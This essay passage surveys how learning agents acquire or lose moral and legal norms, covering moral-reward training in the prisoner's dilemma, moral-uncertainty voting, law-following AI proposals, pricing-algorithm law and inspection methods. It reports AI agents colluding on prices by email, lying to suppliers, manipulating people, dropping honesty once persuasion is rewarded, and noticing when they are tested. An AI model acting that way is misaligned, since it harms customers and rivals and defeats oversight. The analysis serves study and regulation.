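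Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote the norm directly into the reward. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The prompt included the payoffs and the previous round's moves, but it labelled the choices "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game.

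Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards. The table shows what the model receives under each in a round where its opponent cooperates and also cooperated in the round before.

| Reward | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 4 |
| Rule: lose 3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated | 0 | −3 |
| Both players' points added together | 6 | 4 |
| Own points plus the rule | 3 | 1 |

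The main opponent was tit-for-tat, a program that copies the model's last move. After 1,000 rounds of training updates, the model rewarded for its own points had learnt to defect. This was a poor strategy even for maximising its own points, since steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round and steady defection soon earns only 1. The training seems to have favoured the immediate payoff. The model trained on the rule alone almost never broke it. It also came to prefer cooperation generally, although the rule allowed it to defect against a defector. The model rewarded for joint points learnt to cooperate, and the model with the combined reward kept the rule but defected about half of the time.

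Tennant and colleagues then tried the trained models on four other two-player games, with the actions renamed. The model trained on the rule still hardly ever defected against a cooperator. The model trained on joint points cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where defection would have produced more points in total. It had learnt to cooperate, which served the goal in the first game, rather than to maximise joint points. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed, because training had partly tied what they learnt to those words.

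*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the models generalise. This criticism is fair, and the swapped labels support it. A model that learns not to defect against a cooperator in a payoff table may not recognise the same situation when a supplier offers it generous terms by email.

A formula can also supply demonstrations. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated how a selfish player and a morally motivated player would act in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o to reproduce those choices. This avoids the mistakes and prejudices of human demonstrators, but researchers must first state the moral preference exactly, which learning from people was meant to make unnecessary.

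### When a later reward pays for breaches

A firm may take a model that has learnt good conduct and train it further on sales. The new reward replaces the old one, so the earlier norm survives only as a habit. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, like the one that kept Diplomacy agents close to human play, and the same formula shows how much protection it gives. Suppose that a model defects 1% of the time after moral training, and that later training pays 1 extra for each defection:

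| Strength of the penalty for straying (λ) | How often the best policy defects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Tennant and colleagues showed that later training can readily turn a selfish strategy into a moral one. For 500 updates they rewarded a model for its own points, and for the next 500 they gave it a moral reward. By the end it played much like models trained only on the moral reward. They did not try the reverse order, so their experiment doesn't show whether a moral strategy is as easy to remove as a selfish one.

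The closest evidence comes from the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026. Once training rewarded persuasion, written instructions did not reliably keep El and Zou's models or the Old Bailey prosecutors honest. In both cases the norm of honesty came from those instructions and from whatever the developers had taught the models earlier. A norm taught through its own reward might last longer, but these experiments give no particular reason to expect that.

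Some models abandon a norm without any further training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested leading language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game about contributions to a shared fund. The models often failed to act morally when doing so meant losing points, even when the prompt described the moral side of the situation. This is weaker evidence about retraining, but it suggests that the models' habit of following norms is not very strong to begin with.

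In an earlier review of machine morality, Tennant and colleagues cite a suggestion that fine-tuning may leave a model unchanged except for a "safety wrapper" that later training could easily remove. They also cite Railton's argument that ethical reasoning would be harder to remove if a system learnt it together with its other abilities from the start. If so, a firm that retrained such a model to cheat would also damage skills it wanted to keep. But as the Old Bailey models showed, being able to recognise wrongdoing does not guarantee good conduct.

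### Whose norms does the agent learn?

Inferring a reward from biased records doesn't remove the bias and can disguise it. Suppose loan officers refuse profitable applications from one district out of prejudice. They are giving up money, just as the couriers gave up time to avoid the garden, so the method infers a rule against lending there. If the shops in a town have long avoided undercutting one another, it will infer a norm against price cuts. The records may not show whether people passed up a profit out of prejudice, collusion or conscience.

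Demonstrators also disagree. Suppose half of the couriers see nothing wrong with crossing the garden and half think it is never acceptable. In the pooled record, 50 out of 100 take the shortcut, so the inferred penalty is 8, which exactly cancels the time saved. The agent learns that the two routes are equally good, which neither group believes. If only 10 of the 100 object, the penalty drops to 5.8 and an agent that maximises reward will cross every time, so the minority's objection has no effect on the route. The garden's owner may have the best reason to object, but isn't a courier and so doesn't appear in the data.

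Noothigattu and colleagues suggest recording who gave each demonstration. That would reveal the two groups of couriers, but somebody would still have to decide between them. A vote would favour the larger group, just as a redistribution rule trained to win votes can neglect a minority.

People's reasons matter as well as their choices. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, draw on philosophical work that distinguishes a right act from a fitting response to the situation. Giving money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is a fitting response, but giving the same amount to look good is not. This difference affects what a learning agent should do when circumstances change. One courier may avoid the garden because of a dog and another out of respect for the owner. Once the dog has gone, only the second will still avoid the garden, and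 an agent that has learnt only the penalty cannot tell which courier to follow. Knoks and Slavkovik add that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for its decisions beyond having maximised its reward.

Vishwanath and colleagues found no statement of who had decided what was right and wrong for most of the algorithms they reviewed. Where researchers did specify this, they relied on the designer, the user, an expert or a team of people and machines. Letting users set the ethics moves responsibility away from the developer, but when the user is a lender, the lender chooses the norms that protect its borrowers.

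Another approach gives different people different agents. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes five versions of a language model, each trained to follow one moral value, and another model that combines their answers according to a "moral profile". The version trained on respect for authority produced answers that conformed to that value 98.8% of the time, up from 91.6%. However, the classifier that measured this also supplied the training reward, so part of the gain may come from learning to score well on the classifier. Profiles make sense for personal advice but are less useful for setting a price or a tax, because one decision then affects people with different profiles.

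### Letting moral theories vote

A designer who doesn't know which moral theory is right could let several of them influence the agent's decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assign each theory a credence, the probability the designer gives to its being right. They test the idea on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one person. A utilitarian theory counts everybody harmed, while a deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, here counts only those whom the agent harms by intervening.

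The obvious method is to average the theories' scores, weighted by credence. With five people on the main track and equal credences, diverting the trolley scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1, and doing nothing scores 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5, so the agent diverts the trolley. But nobody knows how many units of utilitarian harm equal one broken rule. If the designer multiplies the deontological scores by ten, diverting scores −5.5, so the agent does nothing, although neither theory's ranking of the two actions has changed.

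Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for a voting system in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the units in which it measures value. Their first system, Nash voting, gives all theories an equal number of votes to cast for or against actions, and multiplies the votes by credence. A separate learner casts each theory's votes and tries to get the best outcome by that theory's standard, which leads to tactical voting. In a single decision, each learner puts all its votes on the action that its theory ranks highest, so compromises lose and the theory with the higher credence wins, however many lives are at stake under the other.

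The second system, variance voting, prevents tactics by calculating the votes directly from the scores. For each theory, the program subtracts the average score of the available actions and divides by the standard deviation, so that a change of units makes no difference. It then adds up the results, weighted by credence. In a harder version of the dilemma, the trolley is heading for ten people. The agent can divert it onto a track with two people, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. For this single decision, equal credences produce these votes:

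| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley is not the best action under either theory, but it avoids what is worst under each. Nash voting would select one of the other two actions.

Variance voting is flawed in a different way, because adding an option the agent would never choose can change its decision. In the simple dilemma, with ten people on the main track, one on the other and a 40% credence in the deontological theory, the agent diverts the trolley. If the agent is also given a "doomsday" button that scores very badly under both theories (−300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontological), it does not press the button, but it now lets the trolley hit the ten people. The button stretches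 the range of utilitarian scores so far that the difference between one death and ten hardly counts. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents showed the same effect. A firm that controlled its agent's list of options could exploit this to change a decision.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that some such flaw is unavoidable. If a voting system involves no chance, always respects unanimous preferences and always ignores irrelevant options, then a single theory must dictate the result. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes another way to share out decisions, modelled on a parliament.

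Any such system also needs credences, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest designers could set them from their own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. A survey measures how many people hold a view, which is a reasonable basis for a fair compromise but not for judging whether the view is true. In a society that accepts an unjust convention, the theory that defends it would get a high credence from a survey. The experiments also used small grids with scores the researchers wrote by hand. In a market, somebody would first have to work out how a utilitarian or a deontologist would score each price or sales pitch.

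### Written rules or learnt norms

Written rules have the advantage that people can inspect them before an agent acts. In their review, Tennant and colleagues add that clear rules make it easier for regulators to supervise a system and penalise breaches. Written rules also provide a test of success, which is whether the agent complied with them. An agent that learnt its norms from a record of past conduct can follow that record faithfully and still behave badly. People can also update written rules to match a new law, whereas records of past conduct lag behind it.

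Agents can learn norms from people that written rules leave out. Nobody has managed to define "harm" for every situation a robot might meet, and people follow many norms that they would struggle to state, such as how hard a seller may press a grieving customer. An agent can learn some of these norms from examples, apply them to similar cases and adapt as people's expectations change. But it needs many examples, and people who know that an agent is learning from them can deliberately set bad ones. For example, a group of sellers could teach a newcomer's pricing agent that local shops do not undercut one another.

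Tennant and colleagues recommend combining stated principles with learning. In their experiment, a person stated the principle, and training worked out what to do in each situation. People can also review norms that a program has inferred. A firm could list the penalties found by a method like that of Glazier and colleagues, each attached to a feature such as the hour of a sales call or the customer's district. Reviewers could then keep the penalty on late calls and delete the one on district. They couldn't do this with a neural network trained on human ratings, because it has no separate entry for each penalty.

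## Legal duties, liability and inspection

A firm chooses which norms to teach its agent, and a firm that profits from breaches may teach none. The law applies to every firm, whether or not its owners agree with it, but legislators wrote most of it for people, who make promises and act on intentions.

### Agreement and intent

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two shopkeepers break it if they agree on a minimum price, but not if they watch each other's prices and separately decide not to cut their own. The Q-learners in the simulated markets sent no messages and made no promises, so a court looking for an agreement between them would have only their two tables of numbers to examine.

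Some market-manipulation offences, including spoofing under the US Commodity Exchange Act, depend on intent. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, and their intent separates them from spoofers. A learning agent may cancel large orders because doing so has been profitable, without its owner knowing. A prosecutor would then struggle to show that anyone had the required intent.

Existing law is easier to apply to language-model agents than to agents that learn from reward alone and never write anything down, which are the hardest case. The language-model agents that fixed prices in Vending-Bench did so by email, and cartel investigators have long relied on such messages.

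### Charging the owner or judging the effect

A court could treat an agent's conduct as its owner's. The doctrine of respondeat superior already makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and several legal scholars want to extend it to AI agents. This would work well for a sales agent that defrauds a customer. But the doctrine applies only if the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong), as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in *Law-Following AI* (2025). If two pricing agents each set a high price independently, the doctrine would not make their owners liable, because setting a high price independently is lawful.

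Liability also deters only firms that can pay. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing losses of 10 million. The expected loss is 500,000, but a firm with assets of 1 million expects to pay only 50,000, so it has no financial reason to spend 100,000 on preventing the harm. Insurers could correct this by charging careless firms more. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that sceptics at the workshop doubted that insurers would do so, because insurance against cyberattacks seems not to have led firms to improve their security.

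Legislators can define an offence by its effect instead of by intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason and follows accepted market practice. That definition does not mention intent, so a regulator could apply it to an agent that has learnt to post and withdraw large bids. High prices are harder to judge by effect, because the regulator has to estimate the competitive price and because several firms' actions combine to produce the high prices.

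### Agents built to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on agents themselves and, at least where the stakes are high, require people to build agents that comply with those duties. They have in mind future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including reading statutes.

A loyal agent, which follows its owner's instructions for the owner's benefit, may find that a crime would serve the owner best. O'Keefe and colleagues call the agent an AI henchman if it commits the crime when it expects to get away with it. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, since fines hurt its owner. Agents trained with a penalty in their reward resemble henchmen because they weigh the penalty against the gain from breaking a rule. Claude Opus 4.8 may have made the same comparison when it considered collusion in the vending-machine tests. A law-following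 agent also serves its owner, but it refuses to break the law even when the owner orders it to.

Under the proposal, the agent would become a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. Rights and duties need not match, since the law already protects small children while imposing fewer duties on them. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites Spain's entities without legal personality as a precedent. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that a program is only a tool by arguing that we rightly blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could detect a murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to.

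Another objection is that many offences require knowledge or intent, which an agent may lack. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts cannot observe people's minds either and have to infer mental states from evidence. A court could presume that an agent knew whatever information it had received, and infer its intent from its instructions, training and written reasoning. If a purchasing agent told a supplier that it had a lower offer than any in its records, the court could infer that the agent knew this was false. Finding no guilty reasoning would be weaker evidence of innocence than finding it would be of guilt, because a model may not write down what led to its choice.

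Legislators could also create an offence with no mental element. An agent would commit it by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. This approach suits Q-learners best, since they have no written reasoning to examine.

Developers could instead train agents to follow ethical principles. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law because elected legislatures make it, its main sources are written down, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. A company that trains its own values into an agent has no comparable authority over users who disagree with them.

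The duty to ensure that an agent follows the law could fall on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses it. Legislators could penalise these people after a breach or require the agent to pass a test before release. They could also let people cancel contracts that a lawbreaking agent had induced them to sign, which would make lying much less profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring tests for agents that exercise government power, because immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. They are unsure which advance requirements would be justified for private firms, so their proposal is less developed for agents used by businesses such as shops and traders.

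### Objections to law-following agents

Workshop participants repeatedly worried that treating agents as legal actors would draw attention away from their developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and owners would have their own duty to ensure that their agents obey the law. This reply is convincing only if developers cannot defend themselves by showing that their agent passed a test. Otherwise, they could blame the agent for whatever it did later.

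Other participants argued that nobody could fairly judge an agent's conduct without giving the agent some rights, such as the right to legal counsel or an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this in the workshop report, but think that agents could still have far fewer rights than people.

Complete obedience to the law might also be undesirable. People resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they approve of, and agents that obeyed even rarely enforced rules could make the law stricter in practice than legislators intended. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore put most weight on central parts of the law, such as core criminal law, and might let agents take some legal risks. Someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a firm that profits from risky conduct has a reason to set the limit high.

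A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will obey. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods often fail, and telling an agent the rule may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of language models competed in a simulated market, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Prompts that banned collusion did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

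The proposal would not solve the problem of independent pricing agents, because two agents could obey cartel law exactly and still keep prices high, provided they never agreed to do so. It would do more to stop agents from lying to suppliers or proposing cartels by email. But it leaves open whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and an agent that follows only the wording will still use loopholes.

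### The RealPage settlement

RealPage is the largest provider of software that recommends rents to owners of US apartment buildings. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six landlords to the case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and use it in ways that aligned their pricing. The software also had "guardrails", rules that overrode its model and tended to push rents up. RealPage insists that the data historically lowered rents, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025).

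RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Under the terms filed in November, the software may generally base a recommendation only on public data and the landlord's own confidential data. RealPage may train its models on other confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. Limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may extend this by up to 18 months.

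Neither the government's case against shared pricing nor the settlement covers agents that learn independently. The case relied on agreements, and the settlement restricts how one company's software uses and shares data. In a simulation by Baek and colleagues, landlords ended up with high rents even though each program used only its own records, so they would have complied with the settlement's data rule.

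### California's AB 325

AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing someone into adopting its recommendations (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16729*, 2026). An early draft also targeted pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that provision, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

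The law therefore does not cover two shops whose agents separately learn to keep prices high. If each shop has developed its own program, neither program is a common algorithm. If both shops buy the same product and it uses competitors' data, the product is probably a common algorithm, but a breach still requires an agreement or coercion. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that in practice the ban may cover only what California's existing antitrust law already forbade.

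AB 325 makes lawsuits easier to begin. A plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but not facts that tend to rule out independent action, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains. If the case survives this stage, the plaintiff can usually demand internal records, which may show whether managers arranged the high prices or the agents learnt to charge them without being told to. In the second case, the plaintiff would probably lose.

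### The EU ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closer to judging an agent by its effect. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

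The European Commission's guidelines interpret "purposefully" to include systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report. But the word seems to require intent, and the guidelines do not bind courts, which could interpret it more narrowly.

As the Commission interprets it, the ban can cover an independent agent that learns to manipulate people without communicating with other agents. It would not normally cover agents that only keep prices high, because charging a high price openly does not deceive the buyer. Many smaller deceptions, such as a vending-machine agent withholding a two-dollar refund, also fall outside the ban because they do not cause significant harm. A campaign agent that invents statistics might cause such harm, but a regulator would have to show that its speeches were likely to change people's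 decisions and that significant harm would follow.

### What an inspector could find

Before a firm releases an agent, an inspector can freeze a copy, run it through test cases and examine the strategies it ranks highest. After release, the inspector can compare the agent's conduct with its records and with other firms. Each method has blind spots:

| Conduct | How an inspector could detect it | What could escape |
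|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory quotes | Send in test customers who differ in one detail | Discrimination through a detail nobody varied |
| Invented competing offers | Compare the agent's messages with its stored quotes | Misleading omissions |
| Spoofing | Check whether a frozen agent cancels large orders just before anyone can accept them | A strategy that works only when live traders respond |
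| High prices learnt jointly | Compare margins before and after firms adopt the software | The cause of the rise |

High prices that agents learn to maintain together are especially hard to detect before release, because Q-learners coordinate mostly with the agents they trained with. An agent might therefore pass a test against a standard opponent, then learn to keep prices high with its real rivals. Language models may also detect that they are being tested, or may have seen the test cases in their training data.

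An inspector also needs to know what the agent maximises. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for this purpose in 2022. In these documents, developers state what a system optimises and why, whom it may affect, how they tested it and which failures they expect. They update the report as the system changes and log those changes.

For the shop's agent, a report might give weekly profit as the reward, list refunds as something the reward ignores, and require a review if margins rise by 10%. A reader could spot the missing refunds before any customer lost money. But the reader could not tell from the reward alone whether an agent will compete or keep prices high, because both kinds of agent maximise their owner's profit. Readers would also have to trust the firm that wrote the report, unless an inspector could check it against the code.

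Monitoring after release can catch some of what the report misses. Suppose a petrol station's margin rises from 8 to 10 cents a litre in the year after it installs new software. The owner cannot tell from this whether competition has weakened or demand has grown. A regulator with data from many stations could compare those with and without competitors nearby, as Assad and colleagues did. With dated copies of the agent, an inspector could rerun old versions to find out when its behaviour changed. These checks cannot prove an agreement where none existed, but they can show owners what their agents are doing.

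### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of the harms caused by learning machines. He thought people could fairly be held responsible for a machine's conduct only if they could predict and control it well enough, which the makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot do. He also thought the machine itself was not a suitable target for blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

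One reply is that people can be responsible without foreseeing the exact wrong. An employer who knows an employee is violent and sends him into customers' homes can be responsible for an assault without having foreseen the victim or the day. Similarly, a manager who tells an agent to maximise profit and leaves customers' losses out of the score can foresee that it may profit at their expense, even if the method is a surprise. The manager also decides when to release the agent and whether to keep it running.

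This reply is strong when earlier experiments have shown the danger, as they have for agents rewarded for persuasion. It is weaker when the agents of two careful firms push prices up together, because neither firm controls the other's agent. But each firm can monitor its own margins, so its excuse weakens as evidence builds up.

The law can also require compensation where nobody deserves blame. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. This helps the victims but does not answer Matthias's question about who is morally responsible.

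The workshop report describes two other ways to divide responsibility. One would lower the standard of care for a developer whose agent had behaved more reasonably. The other would treat an agent's conduct as unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the combined average for people and AI agents doing the same work. If that average were 2 injuries per 10,000 customers, an agent that injured 3 per 10,000 would be judged unreasonable, whatever its developer had foreseen. This standard weakens if most agents learn the same harmful strategy, because the average rises and an agent could harm many customers and still count as reasonable.
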